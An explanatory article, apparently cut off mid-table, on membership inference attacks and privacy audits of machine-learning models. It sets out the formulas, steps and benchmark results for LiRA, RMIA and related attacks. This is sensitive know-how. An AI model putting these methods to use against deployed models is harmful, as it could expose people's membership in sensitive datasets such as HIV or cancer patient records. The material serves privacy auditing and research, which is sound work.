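# Auditing machine-learning privacy when no membership inference attack is best everywhere

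## Membership inference and what a privacy audit measures

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a given record was in a machine-learning model's training data. A correct guess can itself harm the person behind the record. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give this kind of model as their example in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, although they doubt that the attacks are much of a threat under realistic conditions.

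The harm done by correctly identifying a member (a person whose records trained the model) depends on what the members have in common. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that revealing membership may be harmless when the training data cover the general population. But a successful attack on a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work reveals that the person has cancer.

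Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, give two reasons to worry about membership inference even though the attacker already holds the record. First, membership in a group can itself be the secret, as when the group is people with HIV. Second, membership inference is the simplest meaningful attack on privacy, so a model vulnerable to it may have more serious problems, such as releasing whole training records. The second reason is also why developers and researchers attack their own models. In this kind of privacy audit, the auditor runs an attack and treats its success as a sign of how much the model leaks.

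### From genetics to machine learning

The idea of membership inference comes from genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test for whether one person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. The test compares the person's genetic variants with how common each variant is in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry. If the person's DNA is in the mixture, it shifts the mixture's frequencies towards that person's variants. The shift at any one position in the genome is tiny, but the test adds up the shifts over hundreds of thousands of positions. It worked even for people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

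This was a problem for medical research because studies that search the genome for variants linked to a disease routinely published such summary statistics. Geneticists had assumed that pooling the data hid the individuals. In response, the US National Institutes of Health removed these studies' aggregate data from public websites, according to *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018).

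Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, extended the attack to trained classifiers. A classifier publishes no averages to put into a formula, so they trained their own "shadow models", which many later papers call reference models, on similar data. Because they knew which records were members for each shadow model, they could train another classifier to recognise how a model's outputs on members differ from its outputs on other records. They then applied that classifier to the target model, the one under attack. Their targets included models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, which they could only query. One of the Google models was trained on Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 main procedures a patient had. For more than 20 of the procedures, over 85% of the records that the attack flagged were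 members.

### The membership game

Researchers define success in the attack through a game. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, present a version that runs as follows:

1. A referee draws a set of records from a population and picks one of them as the target record.
2. The referee tosses a coin in secret. On heads the target record goes into the training set. On tails another record from the same population takes its place.
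3. The referee trains a model on the resulting set.
4. The attacker receives the target record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the model, because nothing else the attacker has depends on the coin. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, prove this for a variant in which the referee trains the model first and the coin decides whether the attacker sees a training record or a fresh one.

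Training a new model for every coin toss takes a lot of computation. As Knolle and colleagues describe, auditors usually train a single target model on a random part of the data, then attack every record and pool the guesses. The split must be random because if members and non-members come from different sources, an attack can succeed by telling the sources apart, and its score no longer measures what the model has memorized. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) reports that, across studies, attack scores depend on how researchers built the dataset.

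### Why models treat members differently

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of its error, on the training records. On average, the model therefore has lower loss and higher confidence on these records, called members, than on comparable records it was not trained on. When the difference is large, the model is overfitted. Overfitting is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data.

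Yeom and colleagues show mathematically that membership is easier to infer when the gap between a model's accuracy on training records and on new ones is larger. The experiments of Shokri and colleagues mostly agree. A Google-trained model that predicted income from census data was 84.8% accurate on its training records and 84.2% on new ones, and the attack did no better than random guessing. A model that sorted shoppers into 100 types was 99.9% accurate on its training records and 65.9% on new ones, and 93.5% of the records the attack flagged as members were members.

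However, the gap alone does not determine how much a model leaks. A third Google model, trained on people's location histories, had almost the same gap as the shopper model (100% against 67.3%), yet only 67.8% of the records flagged as members were members. One of the Amazon models overfitted the shopping data more than the Google model trained on the same data, but leaked less. Yeom and colleagues construct a training algorithm that generalises nearly as well as the ordinary one but lets an accomplice determine membership exactly. That algorithm is deliberately malicious, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it proves that a small gap cannot by itself rule out leakage.

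In ordinary models the more likely cause is memorisation, where a model retains details of single records along with the general pattern. Because the gap is an average, a model can memorise a few unusual records without changing it much. Some memorisation may be unavoidable. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites theoretical work by Feldman showing that near-optimal accuracy on new data requires memorising training labels. Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps against overfitting in their medical models and still found a small group of patients on whom attacks succeeded almost every time. Rare kinds of record were heavily over-represented among the most vulnerable. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the dataset overall.

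### Measures of success

Most attacks give each record a score and flag the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. The table shows two imaginary attacks, each run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 | 2,010 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 | 10 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 60% | 20.1% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 40% | 0.1% |
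| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Precision if half of all records are members | 60% | 99.5% |
| Precision if 1 in 10 is a member | 14% | 96% |
| Precision if 1 in 100 is a member | 1.5% | 67% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equal in number. Some papers instead report the attacker's "advantage", which is TPR minus FPR. Here the advantage is 20 percentage points for both attacks.

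The two attacks have equal accuracy and advantage, but they affect the people in the data very differently. The broad attack is wrong about two in every five people it flags, even in this evenly mixed pool, so anyone it flags can plausibly deny being a member. The narrow attack misses most members but identifies 2,010 of them with near certainty.

Raising the broad attack's threshold until it, too, flags only 10 non-members may or may not help, depending on how its scores are spread. It does not help one common attack, which predicts membership when the loss is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, the same as in the table, but at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% it caught 0% of the members. It failed because some images are easy, and a good model has low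 loss on them whether or not it trained on them. The attack was right for only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It was right for all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it could confidently recognise non-members but not members. An attack with 60% balanced accuracy could therefore catch either none of the members or a fifth of them at 0.1% FPR.

A single threshold gives one point on a curve of TPR against FPR. The auditor traces the whole curve by moving the threshold through its full range, and the area under the curve is the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Carlini and colleagues object that more than half of a typical AUC comes from false positive rates above 50%, where no attacker would operate. They recommend reporting TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together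 with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes TPR at low FPR as the standard measure of practical effectiveness.

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members, and it depends on how common members are. If a fraction p of all candidate records are members, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

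The last rows of the table apply this formula. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because p is often unknown. Jebreel and colleagues reply that p is usually small in practice and that leaving it out makes the attack look more effective than it is. They ask for a precision of at least 95% when one record in ten is a member, a test that the narrow attack only just passes. Both positions are reasonable. TPR at low FPR is better for comparing attacks or models, while a claim about the danger to an actual person needs some estimate of p. That estimate matters most for large language models, whose training data are a tiny fraction of all possible text, so an attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

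In some audits, avoiding missed members matters more than avoiding false alarms. A copyright owner who screens a model for protected works would rather check some files that weren't used in training than miss one that was. For such cases, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allows the attack to miss only 0.1% of members and measures the share of non-members it correctly rules out.

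All these figures pool many records, so they can hide a high risk to individual people. Knolle and colleagues therefore computed an AUC for each record separately, which required training 200 models per dataset, about half of them with any given record and half without it. For each record, they estimated how often a model trained on it was more confident about it than a model trained without it. The attacks looked close to guessing when pooled over all records, but the AUC for individual patients could be nearly 1. In a dermatology dataset, no patients had an AUC of 0.95 or above with the smallest model they compared, while one in ten did with the largest. They add that even pooled TPR at very low FPR fails to show these individual risks.

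### What the attacker and the auditor can see

An auditor usually knows which records are members of the training set, while an outside attacker is trying to find out. Chen and colleagues call these situations "audit mode" and "attack mode". In audit mode, the auditor can use the true membership labels to choose the threshold and other settings that make the attack work best. In attack mode, the attacker must choose them using outside data that resemble the training set. An audit figure is therefore closer to the most that a given method could achieve than to what an outside attacker would achieve with it.

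Attacks also depend on the attacker's access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit a record and see the prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers learned in training). Most published attacks need only black-box access.

Many membership inference attacks need reference models, which show how confident a model tends to be about a record with and without having trained on it. Training these can take a lot of compute, since some attacks need more than a hundred. But an attacker may be able to use an existing one. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models with a single reference model that someone else had trained on another hospital's images, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals,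 so part of the score may reflect differences between the hospitals rather than what the models memorized. A real attacker would often face a similar mix of sources, though.

### Differential privacy and the purpose of an audit

Removing names from records before training does not prevent membership inference. In *De-identification is not enough*, an attack on a classifier trained on de-identified hospital notes reached an AUC of 0.79.

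The main defence with a proof behind it is differential privacy. It guarantees that when two datasets differ in a single record, the training procedure is not much more likely to produce any given result from one than from the other. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1 and about 2.7 when it is 1. A common looser version adds a second number, δ, to allow a small probability that information leaks anyway. Training procedures usually meet the guarantee by adding random noise. Because the guarantee covers everything the procedure outputs, it limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented.

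Per-record differential privacy protects individual records, but a person may have several. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with an ε of 1 per record, attacks on some patients still did better than the per-record limit allows.

Noise also reduces accuracy, so developers often settle for a large ε. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US Census release, which had an ε of 19.61. At that value the factor is over 300 million, and the guarantee alone rules out very little. The true leakage may be far lower, because the guarantee must cover the worst case. NIST recommends audits to complement the theory. The proof sets an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack during an audit shows that at least a certain amount occurs.

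An unsuccessful attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a health-record model part of each patient's history and compared its scores for members and non-members. The difference was slight and not statistically significant, which they took to mean that the model does not substantially reveal membership. That may be right, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues observe that no earlier attack had beaten all the others in every scenario. When Wang and colleagues ran three attacks on one image model at the same false positive rate, the attacks identified sets of members that barely overlapped. A different attack on the health-record model might also have failed, or it might have identified patients that the first one missed. An audit result can therefore depend on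 the choice of attack as well as on the model.

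## How the main attacks work and why they disagree

Two attacks can classify the same record differently because they use different outputs of the model or compare those outputs with different baselines. Chen and colleagues divide an attack into three parts. The signal is the quantity the attacker takes from the target model, such as the loss. Outside knowledge, which comes from reference models or from records known to be non-members, shows what the signal looks like for members or non-members. The decision rule uses the signal to classify the record as a member or non-member, usually with a threshold.

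Early attacks apply the same rule to every record, or to every record in the same class. Most later attacks adjust for how difficult each record is to predict, and much of their disagreement comes from how they estimate that difficulty.

### One rule for many records

The attack of Yeom and colleagues uses only the loss. For a classifier, the loss on a record is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The attacker flags a record as a member if its loss is below the average loss on the training set. An auditor can calculate that average, but an outside attacker has to estimate it. A variant called Attack P uses known non-members to set the threshold, so that a chosen share of them, say 1%, are wrongly flagged as members. This controls the false positive rate but leaves the ranking of the records unchanged.

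Shokri and colleagues instead train membership classifiers on their shadow models' outputs, using the probabilities that a model gives to all the possible classes as the signal. As Wang and colleagues describe, each shadow model gets its own part of the outside data and trains on half of it, and the other half supplies the non-members. The attacker trains a separate classifier for each class and tests a record with the one for that record's class.

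Song and Mittal replace the trained classifier with a threshold on a single number, one threshold per class. Such methods are known as metric attacks. One possible number is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. Ordinary entropy does not depend on whether that class is correct, so Song and Mittal modified it:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i), summed over all classes i other than y.

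Here y is the correct class and p_i is the probability the model gives to class i. If a two-class model gives 98% to one class, the ordinary entropy is about 0.10 whether that class is right or wrong. The modified entropy is 0.0008 if the class is right and 7.7 if it is wrong. Members tend to have low modified entropy, and the attacker uses shadow models to set a threshold for each class.

### Record difficulty

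None of these rules accounts for differences between records of the same class. Carlini and colleagues studied these differences by training 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset. For each image, they compared the losses of models trained with it (its IN models) and without it (its OUT models). Some images had low loss even under their OUT models, because they resembled many other images. Others had high loss unless the model had trained on them. Images also differed in how well a model could fit them after training on them. Membership is easiest to detect for an unusual image that a model can fit well, because its loss is high without training and low with it. When Carlini and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled images to the training data, the IN and OUT models differed far more on these than on ordinary images.

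The two invented records below show why this matters. The scores are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which magnify differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1.

| | Easy record | Hard record |
|---|---|---|
| In the target model's training set? | No | Yes |
| Log-odds under the target model | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Average log-odds under OUT models | 6 | −1 |
| Average log-odds under IN models | 7 | 3 |
| Standard deviation, IN and OUT | 1 | 1 |

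The target model gives the correct class a probability of 99.8% for the easy record, a non-member, and 94.3% for the hard record, a member. The losses are 0.002 and 0.059, so the loss attack ranks the non-member as the likelier member. Any loss threshold that flags the hard record also flags the easy one. But the easy record's score of 6.1 is ordinary for models that never trained on it, while the hard record's score of 2.8 is far above what it gets from models that never trained on it.

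Difficulty calibration corrects for this with reference models. In the version by Watson and colleagues, the score is the average loss under the OUT models minus the loss under the target model. The score is almost zero for the easy non-member and about 1.3 for the hard member, so the member now ranks higher. An earlier attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues also uses IN models and sets each record's threshold near the midpoint between the IN and OUT averages. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint is 6.5 for the easy non-member, which falls below it, and 1 for the hard member, which lies above it.

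Both versions use only averages, but a score two points above average means much more for a record on which models nearly always agree than for one on which they vary widely.

### LiRA

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, also takes this spread into account. Its online form has four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of the available data. For any given record, about half of them are IN models and half are OUT models.
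2. For each record, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log-odds under its IN models, and do the same for its OUT models.
3. Query the target model for the record's log-odds, φ.
4. Treat the IN and OUT scores as two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and calculate how much more likely φ is under the IN distribution than under the OUT distribution. Flag the record if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

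The logarithm of the ratio is

(φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + log(σ_out / σ_in).

When both standard deviations equal σ, as in the table, this simplifies to

((μ_in − μ_out) / σ²) × (φ − midpoint of μ_in and μ_out).

For the easy non-member, the result is 1 × (6.1 − 6.5) = −0.4. For the hard member, it is 4 × (2.8 − 1) = 7.2, so the observed score is over 1,300 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. The second factor in the simplified formula is the distance from the midpoint, as in the attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues. The first factor gives that distance more weight when training on the record changes its score a lot relative to the usual variation between models.

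Carlini and colleagues chose log-odds because they are roughly Gaussian, while losses and raw probabilities are not. Assuming a Gaussian shape lets the attacker describe each distribution with just a mean and a variance, and estimate the probability of scores more extreme than any reference model has produced. On one image classifier, an attack with per-record thresholds on the loss identified 1.7% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Using log-odds and Gaussian distributions raised this to 5.6%. Also querying the target model with mirrored and shifted copies of each image, like those used in training, raised it to 8.4%.

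The online attack takes a lot of computation for an outsider, who must train new models whenever there are new records to test. Offline LiRA uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It scores a record by the probability that a non-member would get a value no higher than φ. The easy non-member is a tenth of a standard deviation above its OUT average and scores 0.54. The hard member is 3.8 standard deviations above its OUT average and scores 0.9999.

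### Attack R and RMIA

Attack R, by Ye and colleagues, resembles offline LiRA without the Gaussian assumption. Its score is the share of reference models that are less confident about the record than the target model is. If the confidence scores were Gaussian and the attacker had unlimited OUT models, the two attacks would give identical results. With a limited number, they differ most at the extremes. Carlini and colleagues point out that with N models, the lowest FPR Attack R can be set to is 1/N, or about 0.4% with 256 models.

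RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, adds a comparison with other records. If the target record x was not in the training set, then some other record z from the population was there in its place. The attacker therefore draws many such records, none of them members, and calculates for each one

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)].

Pr(x|θ) is the target model's confidence in the correct class of x, and Pr(x) is the average confidence over reference models, half of which were trained with x. The first bracket is therefore the target model's confidence relative to the average for x, and the second is the same quantity for z. The RMIA score is the share of comparison records for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a constant of 1 or more. In tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, 2,500 comparison records, a tenth of the training set's size, worked almost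 as well as 25,000.

For the hard member, the target model's confidence is 94% and the reference average is about 61%, a ratio of 1.54. For the easy non-member, the ratio is 1.00. The hard member therefore beats the easy non-member if γ is 1, but not if γ is 2, the value that Zarifzadeh and colleagues used. The choice of γ matters less than this example suggests, because an attacker who uses a higher γ can require a record to win fewer comparisons before flagging it. Setting γ to 1 also makes the decision rule easy to interpret, because flagging the records that beat at least 99% of the comparison records gives an FPR of about 1%.

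Offline RMIA has no IN models, so the attacker estimates the confidence they would have had. The estimate is *a* × (average OUT confidence) + (1 − *a*), where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. To choose *a*, the attacker uses one reference model to attack another and keeps the value that works best. With *a* = 0.3, the value used for one image dataset, the hard record's OUT confidence of 27% gives an estimated IN confidence of 78%, while the true figure in the example is 95%. A single constant cannot be right for every record, although in tests the attack was fairly insensitive to the choice of *a*.

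### Attacks with other kinds of outside knowledge

The quantile attack, by Bertran and colleagues, needs no reference models. The attacker collects records known to be non-members, obtains the target model's score on each, and uses these records and scores to train a regression model. From a record's content, the regression model predicts the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed, and the attacker uses this prediction as the record's threshold. In the example, a perfect regression model would set thresholds for α = 0.1% at 9.1 for the easy record and 2.1 for the hard one. The attack would then correctly classify the easy record, which scored 6.1, as a non-member and the hard record, which scored 2.8, as a member.

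Extreme thresholds are hard to learn from small datasets. Among 10,000 known non-members, only about ten exceed their 0.1% thresholds. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues use a variant in which the regression model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each record. The score is the record's position in the corresponding Gaussian distribution, much as in offline LiRA. LiRA gets its mean and standard deviation by retraining models without the record, whereas the quantile attack predicts them from the target model's outputs on similar records.

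The loss trajectory attack uses how a record's loss changes during training. A model that generalises well may end up with similar losses on members and non-members, but Jebreel and colleagues explain that the losses may have followed different paths. The attacker cannot observe the target model's training, so they reconstruct it by distillation, which means training a copy to imitate the target's outputs. They save the copy after every pass through the data and measure the record's loss on each saved version. They then do the same with a shadow model, whose members they know, to get labelled examples for training a membership classifier.

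BlindMI classifies records in a batch instead of one at a time. The attacker starts with the suspect records and a separate set of known non-members, and measures the distance between the target model's outputs on the two sets. The attacker then moves one suspect record into the non-member set and measures again. The sets move apart if the record is a non-member, because the suspect set now has a higher share of members, and move closer together if it is a member. The method needs no shadow models, but the result for one record can depend on which others are in the batch.

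### Why no attack is guaranteed to win

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, gives the test that catches the most members at any given FPR. The test divides the probability of the evidence if the record was in the training set by its probability if the record was not, and flags the record when this ratio is high. The tester has to know both probability distributions.

Sometimes the attacker has part of this knowledge. Gaucher and colleagues analyse a case where a curator publishes an estimate a of a population's average, and the attacker knows the true average μ. The attacker's score for a record z is the inner product of a − μ and z − μ, which is high when the error in the published estimate points in the direction of the record. For non-members drawn from a standard Gaussian population, the score has a known distribution, so the attacker can set the threshold exactly without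 reference models. Learning the missing facts from data is much harder. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) considers Gaussian data whose features vary together in an unknown way. Estimating that pattern, or estimating the attack score directly, takes a number of samples at least proportional to the number of features.

With a neural network, the evidence is the trained model. Nobody has a formula for how likely training is to produce a particular set of weights, and a black-box attacker cannot see the weights. Attackers therefore reduce the model to one or a few outputs, assume a shape for the distributions of those outputs, and estimate them from limited data. The lemma no longer guarantees that the resulting test is the best.

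*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) shows that LiRA and RMIA can both be derived as estimates of the same log-ratio. LiRA estimates four numbers per record (two means and two standard deviations), while RMIA with γ = 1 is equivalent to estimating only one, an average over all the reference models. Estimating fewer numbers leaves less room for error but discards information. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that models tend to agree more closely about a record once they have trained on it. Of these two attacks, only LiRA uses this narrower spread.

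Zarifzadeh and colleagues instead describe LiRA as an averaged version of RMIA that lacks the comparison with other records. If LiRA's ratios were exact, a single threshold on them would be the best rule for an attacker who sees only the record's own score. In practice the comparison can still help, because the ratios are estimates and because an attacker can use other records to detect that the target model is more confident overall than the reference models. Niu and colleagues combine the two approaches by using LiRA's ratio in RMIA-style comparisons.

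Each attack therefore depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Attack | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | All records are about equally difficult | Some non-members are easier than some members |
| Trained classifier | Shadow models' outputs resemble the target model's | The shadow models' data or training differ from the target's |
| Metric attack | One threshold suits a whole class | Difficulty varies within the class, or the threshold comes from a dissimilar model |
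| Difficulty calibration | Average loss captures a record's difficulty | Scores vary much more for some records than for others |
| LiRA, online | Scores are Gaussian and the attacker has estimated all four numbers well | Reference models are few or mismatched |
| LiRA, offline | A score that is unusually high for a non-member indicates membership | The target model is more confident than the reference models in general |
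| Attack R | There are enough OUT models to show rare scores | The desired FPR is below 1/N |
| RMIA | Average confidence is enough, once compared with other records | The spread of scores carries much of the evidence |
| Quantile attack | A record's content predicts its difficulty | Similar records differ in difficulty, or known non-members are few |
| Loss trajectory | Distillation reproduces the differences that arose in training | The target model's outputs no longer reflect those differences |
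| BlindMI | Members and non-members form distinct groups | Membership barely changes the outputs, as after light fine-tuning |

**Few reference models.** Suppose an auditor has only two OUT models for the easy record, with log-odds of 5.3 and 5.7. The auditor estimates a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, when the true values are 6 and 1. Two scores fall this close together more than a fifth of the time. The target model's score of 6.1 is then three estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. Under offline LiRA, the auditor calculates that only about one score in 740 would be this high if the model hadn't trained on the record, and so flags a non-member at an FPR of 1%. In online LiRA, the log-ratio rises from −0.4 to 2.5, even if the IN estimates are correct. An audit of thousands of records will include many such errors, which can put non-members alongside true members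 among the top-ranked records flagged at a low FPR.

Using one standard deviation for all records removes this false alarm. With a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the log-ratio is −0.2. Carlini and colleagues found that a shared standard deviation works better with fewer than 64 reference models and worse with more. Brännvall similarly found that simpler attacks did better with few models and that LiRA overtook them somewhere between 32 and 64.

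**Mismatched data or training.** Suppose instead the auditor has plenty of reference models, but the target model trained for longer than they did and its log-odds are one point higher on every record. The easy non-member now scores 7.1, and LiRA's log-ratio is 0.6, which wrongly points to membership. RMIA is less prone to this error because the target model's confidence in the comparison records rises too.

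Some mismatches between the reference models and the target model weaken LiRA more than others. Carlini and colleagues found that using reference models with a similar but not identical architecture weakened it only slightly, while a wrong guess about how the developer had altered images during training weakened it more. Training the reference models on images from another source also reduced the number of members caught at low FPR. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, chose LiRA's thresholds using only reference models, and the FPR on the target model often differed from the one they intended.

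**Weak signals after fine-tuning.** Chen and colleagues found weak signals in fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. They attribute this to the small adjustments that fine-tuning makes. If the IN and OUT distributions nearly coincide, even perfect estimates of them help little. For the hard record, the best test at an FPR of 0.1% flags log-odds above 2.1. If training raises the average score from −1 to 3, the test detects the record 82% of the time. If fine-tuning raises it only to −0.5, the detection rate is 0.5%. Most of the attacks Chen and colleagues tried on fine-tuned models performed close to guessing, though the quantile attack did better. The 0.5% limit applies only to attacks on this one score, so an attack that uses more of the model's output might also detect more.

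**Noisy training.** Neural networks are usually trained with differential privacy using DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. The cap narrows the gap between a record's IN and OUT averages, and the noise can make its score vary more from one model to the next, so the gap is harder to estimate reliably. In tests by Chen and colleagues, LiRA's performance fell almost to the level of guessing on a model trained this way, while attacks based on confidence or modified entropy declined much less. But they trained only five shadow models for the attacks that needed them, far fewer than LiRA needs to estimate each record's spread reliably. LiRA's poor result may therefore be due as much to the shortage of shadow models as to the noise.

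## The case for one strong attack with enough computation

Several of the failures described above happen because LiRA has too few reference models, or poorly matched ones, so some researchers conclude that auditors should fix those conditions and keep the attack. They think auditors should use the strongest known attack, with as many reference models as it needs, and that weaker attacks add little. Auditors measure leakage by how many members an attack identifies, so a weak attack can make a leaky model look private. Carlini and colleagues consider it "much more important that attacks are strong (even if slow)" than that they are fast. They also warn that some training methods might seem private only because researchers tested them with weak attacks.

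LiRA is the usual candidate for the strongest attack. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art when it has enough reference models.

### The original comparison

The case for LiRA depends on judging attacks at a low false positive rate, because average measures such as AUC can hide a serious threat to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies a particular 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.51, lower than that of the loss attack, which cannot confidently identify any members.

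Their other reason is that attackers can use membership inference to extract training data. The attacker collects many candidate records and uses the attack to pick out the ones that were in the training data. Missing a training record does little harm, but false positives make the results less useful.

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They ran earlier attacks under the same conditions, and for each one used the threshold that caught the most members at the chosen FPR. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on WikiText-103, a text dataset.

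| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR: LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR: best earlier attack | 2.2% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR: LiRA | 2.2% | 11.2% | 0.09% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR: best earlier attack | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Balanced accuracy: LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Balanced accuracy: best earlier attack | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.7% |

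On the photographs, LiRA identified almost four times as many members as the best earlier attack at 0.1% FPR, and more than ten times as many at 0.001%. On text, its lead at 0.1% FPR was slight. Its balanced accuracy was only a few points higher on the photographs and the same on text, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have had much less reason to prefer it.

Before LiRA, the best attack at 0.1% FPR depended on the dataset: an attack by Long and colleagues was best on CIFAR-10, one by Sablayrolles and colleagues on CIFAR-100, and one by Watson and colleagues on WikiText-103. LiRA beat all three on every dataset, which is the main reason to rely on a single attack. The earlier attacks that did not adjust for each record's difficulty caught at most 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 at this FPR, so running them as well would have added very little.

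LiRA also revealed differences in leakage that simpler measures miss. Some of the CIFAR-10 models that Carlini and colleagues trained had the same generalisation gap but differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA identified.

### Later support

That table did not compare LiRA with RMIA or Attack R at low FPR. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) did so in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images and held back another 25,000 as non-members. LiRA and RMIA each used 256 reference models, and Attack R used the 128 not trained on the record in question. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA identified 9.7% of the members, RMIA 5.0% and Attack R 4.2%. LiRA identified about 93% of the members that at least one of the three attacks identified.

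The 93% figure slightly overstates LiRA's coverage of the members its rivals found, because the total includes the many members that only LiRA found. LiRA missed the remaining 7%, or roughly 180 members. RMIA alone flagged about 1,250 members, and RMIA and Attack R together flagged at most 2,300, so LiRA missed between 8% and 14% of the members its rivals found. That is still a small share, and its rivals missed far more of the members that LiRA found.

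LiRA has also done well on a very different kind of model. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) used it to attack TabPFN, which makes predictions about tables of data without being retrained for each table. With each query, the user supplies a set of labelled records, called the context, and the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record is in it. Instead of reference models, the attack used 128 reference contexts, half of which contained the record.

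Over five datasets, LiRA's mean AUC was 0.727, against 0.554 for the best attack that used a simple threshold. At 1% FPR, it identified 9.9% of members, against 2.6%. In a second set of results from the same paper, however, LiRA's TPR ranged from 1.1% on a blood transfusion dataset, about what guessing would achieve, to 64.3% on a vehicle dataset. The comparison also left out RMIA and all of LiRA's other rivals that adjust for the difficulty of each record. It is good evidence against relying on simple thresholds, but it does not show that LiRA is the best of the stronger attacks.

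Which attack is strongest also depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. LiRA's mean AUC rose to 0.96 when Wahdany and colleagues added 20 mislabelled copies of the target record to the context before running the attack.

### RMIA and small budgets

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA for auditors who have enough computation to train only a few reference models. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 and LiRA 0.53. On ImageNet the figures were 0.72 and 0.59.

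The next table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 as the number of reference models grows. The two studies used different false positive rates, so percentages can be compared only within each study.

| Study | FPR | Reference models | LiRA TPR | RMIA TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues | 0.01% | 1 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| | | 2 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| | | 4 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| | | 254 | 3.4% | 4.3% |
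| Pollock and colleagues | 0.1% | 2 | not tested | 2.6% |
| | | 16 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| | | 64 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| | | 256 | 9.7% | 5.0% |

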